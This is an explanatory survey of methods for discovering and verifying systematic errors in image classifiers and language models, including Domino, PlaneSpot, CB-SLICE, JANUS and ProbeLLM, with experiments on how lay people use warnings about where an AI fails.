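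The second step sorts the cases into 25 groups with a mixture model, a statistical model which assumes that each case came from one of several sources. Each group has a typical content, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. A case's fit to a group is

fit = size of group × match in content × (share of group with the same true label)^γ × (share of group with the same prediction)^γ

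Each group starts with cases almost entirely from one cell of the confusion matrix, so some groups are mostly false positives and others mostly false negatives. The program then alternates between assigning cases to groups by how well they fit and recalculating what is typical of each group. Finally, it keeps the groups in which the predictions differ most from the true labels.

The exponent γ controls how much weight Domino gives to errors relative to content. Suppose the classifier misses 80% of the cars in one group and 20% in another. For a car it missed, the predictions alone give odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the first group. Domino's default of γ = 10 raises these to 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. A car the classifier recognised gets the same odds in favour of the second group. Differences in content can still outweigh these odds, because they can also amount to enormous factors.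 But two photos that look much the same can end up in different groups because the classifier got one right and the other wrong.

A lower γ would keep similar photos together, but the model might not do badly on the resulting groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering γ when the groups seem incoherent and raising it when they contain too few errors.

The third step finds a phrase for each group. Domino averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class, which leaves whatever distinguishes, say, the missed cars from cars in general. It then returns the phrase whose embedding best matches this difference. In one set of tests, the candidate phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia. For X-rays, they were 159,830 pieces of text from doctors' reports. Domino returns the best match even if the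 right phrase isn't on the list.

Domino needs only the classifier's predictions, so an auditor who can't see the model's weights can use it. But its groups and phrases depend on what CLIP represents as similar. A phrase can accurately describe what the errors share without naming their cause. Eyuboglu and colleagues also warn that CLIP may reflect biases in the web data it was trained on, so Domino could miss some groups of people and give developers a false sense of security.

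### Results on planted errors

Domino's developers tested it on classifiers that they had trained to have known weaknesses. They altered datasets of photos, chest X-rays and brain recordings by making one type of case rare, making a feature correlate with the label, or giving one type of case many wrong labels. They then trained classifiers on the altered data and kept the 1,235 combinations of dataset and classifier in which the classifier did badly on the intended group.

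Domino identified the group in 36% of these, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On the everyday photos, it ranked the group's name or a synonym first, out of thousands of phrases, in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness. These were leading results in 2022, but Domino still usually failed to find a weakness that was known to be there.

One of the competing methods sorted the cases into the cells of the confusion matrix, without looking at their content. It did better than Domino's grouping when a feature was correlated with the label. The chest drains suggest why this may be. A classifier that relies on drains will mostly miss collapsed lungs that have no drain and wrongly flag healthy lungs that have one, so the false negatives and false positives already form the right groups. Domino's grouping is more useful when the weak group is scattered among many other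 errors. On rare and mislabelled types of photo, it scored about twice as high as the next-best method.

PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method from the same year, also came with a benchmark of planted weaknesses. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) found that a single planted weakness is easier to discover than several at once, so tests with only one may make a method look better than it is.

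Each test case in these benchmarks contains a real weakness, so the benchmarks can't measure how often someone who looks at a proposed group will believe in a weakness that doesn't exist.

### Fifteen people and sixty groups of photos

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) measured this for Domino and PlaneSpot. PlaneSpot takes the classifier's own internal representation of each case instead of CLIP's, reduces it to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence, and groups cases by the result. It then gives the highest rank to groups with both a high error rate and many errors. All four researchers had helped create PlaneSpot, so they had no obvious reason to favour Domino.

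They trained a neural network to detect objects in everyday photos and chose five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They didn't plant any weaknesses. For each object, Domino and PlaneSpot each supplied four groups of photos, and a baseline supplied four random samples of photos where the network had missed the object. That made 40 algorithmic groups and 20 random ones. Every photo contained the object, so all the errors were false negatives.

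Each of the 15 participants saw 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they first saw 40 random photos of the same object for comparison. They then saw 20 photos from the group, with the misses outlined in red, and the network's accuracy on those photos and overall. They wrote one description that fitted as many of the 20 photos as possible, marked the photos it fitted and rated how hard it was to write. Three people described each group, giving 180 hypotheses in total about where the network fails.

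The researchers then checked whether the hypotheses were true. For each one, they used CLIP to find the 80 photos most similar to the description, looked through them by hand and kept up to 40 that really matched. They dropped 44 hypotheses with fewer than 15 matching photos. For the other 136 they calculated

gap = accuracy on typical photos of the object − accuracy on photos that match the description

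and counted a hypothesis as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. Since every photo contained the object, this is the same as asking whether the false negative rate was at least 20 points higher for the described photos.

| | Random misses | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 35% (18 of 51) | 49% (20 of 41) | 73% (32 of 44) |
| Photos the description fitted (of 20) | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

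(The paper's appendix gives slightly different totals, which don't add up to 136. The counts above fit all of its percentages.)

Domino's groups were clearly better than random groups of misses. PlaneSpot's advantage over the random groups was not statistically significant, and Domino's advantage over PlaneSpot fell just short of significance. Participants found both methods' groups easier to describe than the random ones, but about half of their hypotheses from PlaneSpot's groups and a quarter of those from Domino's were wrong.

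The 35% for random misses is harder to interpret because no one was asked to guess the network's weaknesses without seeing any errors. Some of these correct hypotheses may therefore come from common sense about which photos are difficult.

The most important result is that coherence, meaning how well a single description fits the group, had little connection with whether the description was correct. Earlier studies had treated a coherent group as a success in itself. Among the Domino and PlaneSpot hypotheses, the number of photos a description fitted had a correlation of only 0.08 with the size of the gap, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the hypotheses from these two methods.

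People also saw different things in the same photos. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 10 of the 40 algorithmic groups, including a PlaneSpot group that everyone described as broccoli on pizza. For 12 groups, all three descriptions were different. These counts favor agreement, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so. Of the 48 pairs of descriptions counted as equivalent, both annotators accepted only 26.

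### Why a convincing group can be wrong

Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods produce misleading groups because they are designed to return errors. A method can collect the model's errors on one type of photo and leave out its correct predictions, even if the model does no worse on that type than on any other.

Here is an invented example. A detector sees 1,000 photos of giraffes and finds the giraffe in 830 of them, so its accuracy is 83%. In 200 of the photos the giraffe stands by a fence, and in 40 others it stands with zebras. A slice discovery method proposes one group for each, and a viewer describes them correctly as far as the photos go:

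| | "Giraffes by a fence" | "Giraffes with zebras" |
|---|---|---|
| Photos shown to the viewer | 20 | 20 |
| Photos the description fits | 18 | 12 |
| Accuracy on the photos shown | 10% | 10% |
| All photos that match the description | 200 | 40 |
| Misses among them | 34 | 24 |
| Accuracy on all matching photos | 83% | 40% |
| Gap | 0 points | 43 points |

The zebra group is messier than the fence group but points to a real weakness in the detector. The fence group looks more convincing because its description fits nearly every photo and the detector failed on 18 of the 20, but the detector is exactly as accurate with fences as without them. It found the giraffe in 166 other fence photos, which the method put in different groups because the detector got them right.

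To tell the difference, the viewer would also need to see the fence photos in which the detector found the giraffe. The 20 photos alone aren't enough, just as the ages of the clinic's missed patients weren't enough to show whether its classifier did worse on older people.

Domino's groups can include correctly classified cases, so they aren't all as lopsided as the fence group. But the high default for γ favors lopsided groups, and so does keeping only the groups with the most errors.

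### How much the experiment can show

The participants were computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field, or had worked in it, so the study can't show how people without this background would do. They might be more easily misled, but those who know the subject well, such as radiologists or content moderators, might write better descriptions than the students.

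It also doesn't cover false positives. A photo without a giraffe can show almost anything, so photos wrongly flagged as containing one might be hard to describe. But the wrongly flagged comments in Dhara and Sheth's paper often depended on a single trigger word, which would be easy to spot.

The percentage of hypotheses that count as correct depends heavily on how one checks them. Johnson and colleagues used the 100 photos that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli" as typical broccoli photos. The network was right about 88% of those but only 58% of all broccoli photos, because CLIP tends to retrieve clear, unobstructed views. If the network were right about 60% of the photos matching some description, the description would count as correct when compared with the 88% but wrong when compared with the 58%. The researchers chose the easier photos for comparison because CLIP had also retrieved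 the matching photos, so those were probably easier than average too.

Comparing with all photos of the object instead lowered the shares of correct hypotheses to 20% for random misses, 41% for PlaneSpot and 53% for Domino. Also changing the method of searching for matching photos raised the shares to 48%, 67% and 89%. The order of the three methods stayed the same, and coherence did not predict correctness in any of the comparisons. Domino may have had a small advantage throughout, since CLIP both formed its groups and found the photos for checking them.

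The lack of a connection between coherence and correctness is also uncertain, because with only 85 hypotheses, the result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.3. An accuracy based on 15 photos can easily be off by 25 points, which makes any connection harder to detect. But even a correlation of 0.3 would be far too weak to justify trusting a hypothesis because it fits the photos.

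Some later evaluations don't account for this. In the *HiBug2* (2025) study, four practitioners said which of two tools they preferred. One criterion was partly whether the groups matched where the practitioners expected the model to fail, so a plausible but false weakness could score well. *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores groups by how purely they match known failures and deliberately gives no credit for completeness.

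### Checking every matching case

The obvious remedy is to find all the cases that match a description, including those the model got right, and measure the error rate on them. Several of Johnson and colleagues' participants asked for something like this, wanting more photos on which to test their descriptions. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a tool that lets users keep testing and adapts to what they find. Users found nearly twice as many failures with it as with a version that didn't adapt. *GH-ESD* (2025) first generates possible patterns, then tests statistically whether they affect the model's performance.

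Finding the matching cases is usually the hard part. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who notices that a toxicity classifier has flagged a few harmless comments about Muslims. To find out whether this is a pattern, the developer needs all the comments about Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for the word "location" found 6% of the reviews about location. A much longer list of search terms, which the researchers wrote after reading many of the reviews, found 65%.

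Their solution, semantic data slicing, is to have a language model read every text. The user names a criterion, such as "Muslim", and the program turns it into a yes-or-no question. A strong language model can answer the question for eight sample texts, which a smaller, cheaper model then uses as examples to label the whole dataset. Labeling 6,000 comments took about 15 minutes and cost $1.70. The researchers estimate that human labelers would have cost $432.

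The researchers tested the method on 26 groups whose members were already known. The best fully automatic version averaged 72% on F1, which combines precision with the share of the group found. Some of the apparent mistakes came from errors in the original labels, as with Luschi and colleagues' device reports. Of 40 comments the program seemed to have wrongly included, the researchers thought 24 did belong.

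Even so, the groups were accurate enough to find the weaknesses. The classifiers were significantly less accurate than average on 7 of the 26 groups as defined by the original labels, and the program's labels identified the same 7 plus one false alarm. But the program's labels can understate a weakness. On comments that mentioned homosexuality, one classifier's accuracy was 10.7 points below average according to the original labels but only 5.7 points below according to the program's, presumably because the program's group also included ordinary comments.

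Only one of the seven real weaknesses was larger than 20 points, so Johnson and colleagues would have counted the other six as wrong hypotheses. An auditor should therefore report the size of the gap and the number of cases behind it, not just whether a hypothesis passed. The type of error also matters. Yang and colleagues compared overall accuracy, but the developer suspected false positives, so the right comparison is between the false positive rates for harmless comments about Muslims and for other harmless comments.

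Checking a description also forces people to decide what it means, even if it seemed clear at first. Yang and colleagues tried their method with a researcher who wanted to study texts about gender. The program returned many texts that merely contained words like "he" or "she", and the researcher realised they were actually interested in power imbalances.

### Asking a person which cases belong

Some groups are hard to define in words even though a person can recognise their members. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the user starts with a few confirmed members, and a program keeps suggesting further cases for the user to check. In the paper's example, GPT-5 wrongly said that Montreal is further north than London. The program might next suggest a case where GPT-5 wrongly said to travel south from Ulaanbaatar to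 reach Paris. The user would confirm that the two mistakes belong together, because both times GPT-5 seems to have assumed that the colder city was further north.

The program receives the classifier, a large set of cases with true labels, a small set of cases whose group membership is known, and a limit of K questions. It trains a second classifier to predict membership, asks the person about a case, retrains on the answer, and repeats until it reaches the limit. The strategies that worked best select the cases where the second classifier is least certain, because those answers are the most useful for training it.

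Zhang and colleagues tested this on toxic comments. After 250 of the 12,504 available answers, the best version predicted with 85.8% accuracy whether a comment belonged to a group called "disagree", which was based on readers' reactions. Groups defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred answers, while predictions for some groups based on reactions barely improved with fewer than a thousand. The paper doesn't report what share of comments belonged to the "disagree" group. If it was 20%, a program that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate.

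In these tests, the researchers took answers from labels already in the dataset instead of asking people, so the same question always got the same answer. Johnson and colleagues' viewers often disagreed about what a group was, so people's answers would probably be less consistent and the program would need more of them.

Having people confirm which photos belong to a group also doesn't solve the problem of the giraffes by the fence if they see only the detector's misses. They could correctly confirm all 34 fence photos among the misses and still believe that fences cause the detector to miss giraffes. The program also has to find the 166 fence photos in which the detector succeeded.

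## Checking whether a named cause of error is real: CB-SLICE and JANUS

Suppose a team has checked every photo and found that a detector misses 30% of the giraffes standing by a fence and 10% of the others. The team concludes that fences cause the extra misses, but it could be wrong. The gap may be luck, especially if the team tried dozens of descriptions before finding this one. Or the gap may be real but caused by bad light, if most of the fenced giraffes are in zoos and the light there is bad. More photos would help show whether the gap was luck but, as with the shadow and the old scanner, might not separate the effect of fences from the effect of bad light.

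Two methods from 2026 each address one of these problems. CB-SLICE uses classifiers that let people see and change the named features behind a prediction. JANUS estimates how large a gap chance alone would produce.

### A classifier that predicts concepts first

A concept bottleneck model classifies images in two stages. First, a neural network gives a probability for each item on a fixed list of concepts, such as "asymmetrical" or "irregular border". The second stage predicts the label from those concepts alone. Training requires a label for every concept in every image, as well as the usual labels, but an auditor can then overwrite a concept's probability and see how the prediction changes, which is hard to do with an ordinary network.

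*CB-SLICE*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses these interventions to group and name a model's errors. The researchers object that tools such as Domino get their descriptions from a separate model, so a description may be largely unrelated to how the classifier works. In a concept bottleneck model, the concepts directly determine the label.

The method starts with the cases the model got wrong and scores each concept by how far the prediction shifts when the concept is set to 0 (absent) or 1 (present):

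concept score = (1 − p) × D(prediction with concept at 0, original prediction) + p × D(prediction with concept at 1, original prediction)

Here p is the model's own probability that the concept is present. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is the sum, over all labels, of the new probability times ln(new/old), and it is 0 if nothing has changed. The method averages each concept's scores over the errors in each true class and keeps the highest-scoring concepts, ten per class in the experiments.

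Here is an invented example with a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, that the model misses:

| Concept | True value | Model's probability | Passed to the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetrical | Yes | 40% | No |
| Irregular border | Yes | 90% | Yes |
| Dark skin | Yes | 95% | Yes |

The second stage starts from −2.5, adds 3 for asymmetry and 1 for an irregular border, and gives skin colour no weight. This lesion scores −1.5, which corresponds to an 18% chance of melanoma. Setting asymmetry to 1 raises the chance to 82%, a divergence of 0.95, while setting it to 0 changes nothing. The concept score for asymmetry is therefore 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. The irregular border scores 0.005 and dark skin scores 0.

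Next, the method clusters the errors by the model's confidence in the selected concepts. It favours clusters whose members have the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts, so that each cluster contains one kind of mistake. In the example, one cluster might hold asymmetrical melanomas that the model labels symmetrical. Another might hold symmetrical melanomas that the second stage fails to classify as melanoma, even though every concept was predicted correctly.

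Finally, the method names each cluster after the concepts that most change the probability of belonging to it. It finds them with the same formula, using this probability in place of the predicted label. It also shows whether the model predicted each concept correctly. For the first cluster, a doctor would see something like "not asymmetrical (wrong)", which is more specific than "asymmetrical moles".

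The example also shows how the method could miss a cause of error. The model may misjudge asymmetry because the skin is dark and the edges are harder to see. But dark skin has a score of 0, so it can't appear in any cluster's name if the method keeps only the top two concepts. The paper's introduction uses melanoma on dark skin as an example of a group such methods should find.

The concept score also depends on the model's confidence. If the model had given asymmetry a probability of 2%, the score would have been 0.02 instead of 0.38, even though the mistake would have been worse. A more direct test would set each concept to its true value and count how many errors disappear. The researchers have the labels to do this but don't report such a count.

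### How well it finds known weaknesses

The researchers tested the method on four image datasets with known weak groups. In Waterbirds, for example, the training images include 3,498 landbirds on land but only 184 on water, so models tend to associate water with waterbirds. In MNIST-Sum, the task is to add two handwritten digits from 0 to 3. The training set has 250 images of most pairs but only 25 of the pair of twos, and 90% of the pairs of ones are red.

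For each weak group, the researchers took the best-matching cluster and checked how many of its ten most typical members belonged to the group. These are the averages for models whose two stages they trained together:

| Dataset | Known weak groups | Domino | Best of four other methods | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water, waterbirds on land | 62% | 25% | 83% |
| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 64% | 41% | 84% |
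| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 86% | 84% | 91% |
| MNIST-Sum | Pairs of ones that aren't red, pairs of twos | 41% | 50% | 100% |

(For CelebA, the accuracy figures in the appendix suggest a different weak group. The model identified the sex of 98% of women wearing lipstick but only 71% of those without it.)

CB-SLICE has the best score on every dataset here, but the comparison favours it in two ways. First, it clusters only errors, whereas Domino also has to handle the correct predictions. On Waterbirds, the accuracy figures imply that the two weak groups make up about 48% of the errors but only 5% of the images, so even a random sample of errors would contain many images from those groups. The researchers also think CB-SLICE's advantage probably comes from clustering only errors. Second, CB-SLICE produced more clusters (ten on Waterbirds, compared with Domino's four), which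 helps because the measure counts only the best match for each group. *GH-ESD* reports a score of 100% for Domino on Waterbirds in a different set-up, so the 62% here may be a poor guide to Domino's performance in general.

In one cluster of errors, the model classified landbirds as waterbirds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized. About 94% of the birds labelled medium-sized in the dataset are waterbirds, so the mistake about size made the wrong label likely. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone can't explain these errors. For a similar cluster, Domino and another captioning tool mostly produced background words such as "beach" and "ocean".

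### Errors that don't come from a wrong concept

The results in *CB-SLICE* contradict its introduction, which says that systematic errors "must originate" in the concept predictions. In MNIST-Sum, the model got every pair of twos in the validation set wrong. The first stage correctly predicted both digits, but the second stage gave the sum as 5 because it had been trained on too few examples of that pair. The researchers recognise this kind of failure later in the paper and suggest collecting more examples of the rare combination. This is useful advice, since better concept predictions wouldn't help.

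Missing concepts are a harder problem. Suppose that many of the melanoma photos in the training data contain a ruler, but "ruler" isn't on the concept list. The second stage can't use the ruler directly, but the first stage might learn to predict "asymmetrical" whenever a ruler appears. CB-SLICE could then correctly trace a false alarm to a wrong prediction of "asymmetrical" without revealing the ruler's role. The method explains how the model gets from concepts to a label, but not how its neural network gets from the image to the concepts. To find out whether the ruler matters, somebody has to remove it from the photo and run the model again. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs complete and accurate concept labels and may work less well without them.

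Concept scores can also carry hidden information, a problem known as leakage. If the second stage receives probabilities, the first stage can learn to send 0.71 for one kind of lesion and 0.74 for another, and the second stage can use the difference. The score would still be labeled "asymmetry" but would also indicate the kind of lesion. The researchers reduce leakage by rounding each concept to yes or no before passing it on, but this probably doesn't remove it completely. When both stages train together, the first is rewarded for correct labels as well as correct concepts, so it may learn to mark a suspicious lesion as asymmetrical even when it isn't.

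All of this requires a concept bottleneck model, and most classifiers in use aren't built this way. The researchers reply that such models are becoming more accurate, that one can be built on top of an existing network, and that it's increasingly common to train a separate model to study a dataset. But a separate model can have different weaknesses. On MetaShift, an ordinary network recognised 76% of dogs indoors, while the concept bottleneck models recognised 42% or 48%. An auditor could learn something about the data from one of these models, but couldn't assume that the ordinary network makes the same mistakes for the same reasons.

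### Making decoys to measure luck

CB-SLICE has no test of whether a cluster is a fluke. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, present a procedure called JANUS that tries to provide one. It audits language models, programs that answer questions in text, and begins with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of the questions. The researchers call these descriptors. For each descriptor, they calculate

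gap = error rate on questions with the property − error rate on questions without it

In a small sample, a model's error rates on questions with and without a given property can differ widely by chance. If the property applies to half of 57 questions and the model gets about half of the 57 wrong, the two rates will differ by at least 10 percentage points nearly half the time, even if the property has no effect. An auditor who tries 34 such properties should expect about 15 gaps this large.

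A decoy is a descriptor with its answers shuffled. If 20 of 57 questions are long, the decoy assigns "long" to 20 questions at random and leaves the record of which answers were wrong unchanged. Any gap it shows must be luck. JANUS makes 100 or 200 decoys and uses them to choose a threshold. If R real descriptors and D decoys have gaps at least as large as the threshold, in either direction, then

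estimated share of false findings = (number of real descriptors / number of decoys) × D / R

JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is 10% or less. It then checks the descriptors that pass, using questions the researchers had set aside. On those questions, the gap must have the same direction and still be at least 10 points.

The researchers first tried this on 160 questions they had written for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. To answer each one, the model must find a project's code in a set of tables. Half the questions require one lookup, from project to code, and half require three, from project to vendor, vendor to subsidiary and subsidiary to code. On one of the three-lookup questions, the model stopped after the first lookup and returned the vendor's identifier.

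The audit had ten descriptors and 200 decoys, so each decoy above the threshold counted as 0.05 of a false finding. Six descriptors passed, the weakest with a gap of 25 points. At most 12 of the 200 decoys can therefore have had a gap that large. All six also passed the check on new questions:

| Questions | Error rate with the property | Error rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Three lookups | 65% | 7.5% |
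| Three lookups, asked indirectly | 72.5% | 24% |
| Three lookups, asked indirectly, with confusing extra rows | 70% | 31% |
| Three lookups, with confusing extra rows | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Three lookups, in flattened tables | 57.5% | 29% |
| Needed rows near the end of the tables | 22.5% | 50% |

Five of these six involve three lookups, and the researchers treat them as one pattern. The row about flattened tables has a high error rate because of the lookups. Flattening, if anything, went with fewer errors, since the counts imply that among the questions with three lookups, the model got 72.5% wrong when the tables were *not* flattened. The pattern isn't due to chance, but a reader could wrongly conclude from that row that flattened tables cause errors.

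### What the audit can miss

Repantis and colleagues then applied JANUS to two public sets of questions. They tested seven descriptors on MuSiQue, where answers require facts from several paragraphs, and 41 on the shorter documents in LongBench v2. No descriptor passed the decoy threshold on either set.

SliceLine, an earlier program that searches for groups with high error rates, did find groups in both. One LongBench group had an error rate of 93%, compared with 51% overall. It consisted of questions about relatively short texts that shared many words with the question and contained few names. The high error rate might reflect a real weakness or just be the result of a long search.

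In a separate analysis of the LongBench results, 20 of 34 candidates had gaps of at least 10 points, but only one had a gap larger than those of 95% of the decoys. For that candidate, the model's error rate was 36 points *lower* on questions about texts with many names. Luck often inflates the largest gap in a search, and this one shrank to 5 points on the questions set aside for checking.

The researchers acknowledge that JANUS doesn't guarantee that 90% of its findings are real. To measure how often it reports false patterns, they shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times, so that any pattern it found was false. With the LongBench descriptors, at least one false pattern passed the decoy threshold in 23% of the shuffles, and at least one also survived the check on new questions in 8.5%.

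The 23% is unsurprising because, if no pattern is real, the 41 descriptors behave much like 41 extra decoys. A lone descriptor passes if its gap is larger than every one of the 100 decoys' gaps, and the largest of 141 similar gaps belongs to a real descriptor about 29% of the time. The actual figure is probably lower because of ties and overlap among the descriptors. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced the share of shuffles with a false report that survived both checks from 8.4% to 3.7%.

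A standard alternative to decoys is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each descriptor, an auditor calculates how often shuffling would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. The procedure ranks these probabilities from smallest to largest, compares the one at rank r with 10% × r / (number of descriptors), and accepts every descriptor down to the last one that meets its limit. It chose the same six descriptors in the controlled audit and none in the other two. With the same check on new questions, it gave a false report in only 1.4% of the LongBench shuffles. Repantis and colleagues don't claim that decoys are better. Decoys may be easier to explain to a client, but an auditor who can use the standard procedure probably should.

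Both kinds of check make it harder to detect real patterns in small samples. The researchers simulated audits of the same sizes with one genuine pattern:

| True gap in error rates | Controlled audit | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 10 points | 3.3% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| 15 points | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% |

The percentages show how often JANUS confirmed the pattern. To confirm it about 80% of the time, JANUS needed a true gap of 36 or 37 points in the first two audits and 46 or 47 in LongBench. A larger sample would let it confirm true gaps well above 10 points more often, but not a true gap of 5 points, because JANUS requires an observed gap of at least 10.

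*GH-ESD*, a method for programs that find objects in photos, checks a pattern by using a separate model to score how well each object fits a description. It then tests whether errors become more common as the fit improves. *GH-ESD* accepted "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" but rejected "very distant cars", for which the errors showed no consistent trend. These scores contain more information than a yes-or-no property. However, the standard version looks at many stretches of the data and keeps the steepest rise, so a rise due to chance is more likely to pass.

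The test data also made the task easier because the researchers had replaced the detectors' predictions with correct answers for objects outside the known weak groups. This removed most of the stray errors that could produce a false pattern. A version based on rank correlation, which can be combined with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, did about as well as the standard one and seems safer.

### ProbeLLM: searching for failures without a bar

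*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for errors instead of studying an existing set. It starts with questions from public tests. A language model then writes new ones, using web searches and code to establish the answers. Some new questions explore topics the search hasn't covered, and others are small variations on an earlier question. The program returns most often to questions whose variations have produced many failures, but it also gives extra weight to questions it has rarely tried.

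ProbeLLM then groups the failures by topic and type of mistake, and a language model describes each group. The describing model also receives some of the nearest questions that the tested model got right, to show where the weakness ends. The giraffe example suggests that this is better than showing only failures. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, ProbeLLM found 19 groups of failures, compared with four from existing tests.

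It is less clear how many of these groups are real weaknesses. None of the steps in the algorithm compares error rates inside and outside a group on new questions or corrects for the number of groups. Huang and colleagues do offer a proof that the method will identify a weakness, but the proof counts finding one more failure among n similar questions as success:

chance of success ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

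where p is the lowest failure rate among those questions. Suppose that a model fails 10% of all questions completely at random, so that it has no special weakness anywhere. After any failure, 30 variations would produce another one with a probability of 96%. By this standard, every failure would lead to a "weakness".

People who reviewed the results picked out the odd one 93% of the time when shown four failures from one group and one from another. They gave the descriptions average scores between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. But they judged the descriptions from examples of failures, and in an experiment with photos, Johnson and colleagues found almost no connection between how well a description fits such examples and whether it is true.

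Some failures may also come from mistakes in the test's reference answers. Reviewers judged about 94% of the reference answers they checked to be correct. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than Llama, failed 29% of its questions on average. If 6% of the reference answers to its questions were wrong, those errors could account for up to a fifth of its apparent failures.

ProbeLLM would work well as a source of ideas to test with JANUS or the standard procedure. An auditor could turn each of its descriptions into a yes-or-no property, write new questions with and without that property, and compare the error rates. The new questions matter because ProbeLLM's search selected its own questions partly for being likely to produce failures.

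### What a lay person can read

All three methods produce something that people can read without training, but the evidence behind it is much harder to check:

| Output | What a lay person can do | What only an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE: "The program wrongly took the mole to be symmetrical" | Compare this with the mole | Whether correcting the concept corrects the prediction, and whether the list of concepts leaves something out |
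| JANUS: "Wrong on 65% of questions that need three lookups, 7.5% of those that need one" | Double-check answers to long questions | How many patterns were tested, and whether the rules were fixed beforehand |
| ProbeLLM: a description of a weak topic | Take more care with that topic | Whether the model does worse on new questions about it |

A patient can do the most with the concepts. If the program passes each one to the second stage as yes or no, she may notice that it has called an obviously lopsided mole symmetrical, and her doctor can correct the concept and see whether the prediction changes. She doesn't need to know the true diagnosis for this. Concepts such as "irregular border" may be harder for her to judge, and she can't tell whether the second stage works well.

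Negative results are the easiest to misread. An audit the size of the LongBench one would have missed a real 15-point gap 96% of the time, so "We tested 41 possible patterns and confirmed none" does not show that the program has no particular weaknesses. A public notice should include how large a gap the audit could have detected.

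## Telling users where a classifier fails: experiments with lay people

A public notice about where a classifier fails is useful only if it helps its readers make better decisions. They might ignore it, distrust the classifier everywhere, or realise that the classifier is probably wrong without having a better answer. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such notices on 225 people with little expertise in the tasks.

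### Thirty cases, ten warnings

The participants worked through the website Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each did one of three tasks. Some judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. Others sorted satellite images into ten types of landscape, and the rest identified birds from ten species. For each task, one group worked alone, one saw an AI's answers, and one saw the AI's answers along with warnings. Each group started with 25 people, but the researchers later excluded 16 participants for inattention or extremely low scores.

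The researchers simulated the AI, setting its answers in advance so that everyone saw the same number of mistakes. Each person labelled 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases. The other ten came from two groups on which it performed poorly, and it was right on two of the five cases in one group and one of the five in the other. The researchers told people that the AI was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 73% of the 30 cases. The warnings appeared next to the ten cases from the weak groups and gave the AI's accuracy on cases of that type.

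| | Hotel reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right 40% of the time | Reviews under 50 words | Clouds and glaciers | Cactus wrens and house wrens |
| AI right 20% of the time | More than three exclamation marks | Meadows and golf courses | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |
| Overall: warnings compared with no AI | Better | No significant difference | Better |
| Overall: warnings compared with AI alone | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
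| Weak groups where warnings beat AI alone | None | None | Woodpeckers |

People with warnings scored 6 to 22 percentage points higher than people without an AI on the reviews, and 0 to 16 points higher on the birds. But this comparison combines the effect of the warnings with the effect of the AI. Adding warnings to the AI's answers made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any task, though the groups were so small that a gain of five points could easily have gone undetected.

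The warnings clearly led people to override the AI when it was wrong in only one of the six weak groups. People without an AI could tell the woodpeckers apart fairly well, but those who saw the AI's wrong answers often accepted them. The warnings mostly undid this harm. People classified the satellite images with about 90% accuracy on their own and spotted the AI's mistakes without a warning.

The results for reviews are more puzzling. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was likely to be wrong. Yet a review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Reversing the AI's answer whenever a warning appeared, and accepting it otherwise, would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%. The participants with warnings scored below 73%, so they would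 have done better by accepting every answer. A warning worded "the opposite of this answer is usually right" might have worked better, because people wouldn't have had to work that out from a percentage.

Cabrera and colleagues also think that the warnings made people rely more on the AI elsewhere, though they report no significant difference on the 20 ordinary cases between people who had the warnings and people who had only the AI. The effect is plausible, because someone who knows where an AI fails has less reason to doubt its other answers. In the experiment, the researchers had planted the weaknesses, so they could warn people about all of them. Real developers know only some of their model's weaknesses, and the machine learning students who studied Domino's groups were often wrong about what the errors had in common. If people treat the absence of a warning as reassurance, an incomplete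 list could make them trust the AI too much.

The warnings didn't significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again, so a survey would not have shown the improvement on woodpeckers. People may also need practice before warnings help. On the reviews, people who saw warnings started at about the same accuracy as people who had only the AI, but improved by about 0.6 percentage points per case, or 18 points over the task.

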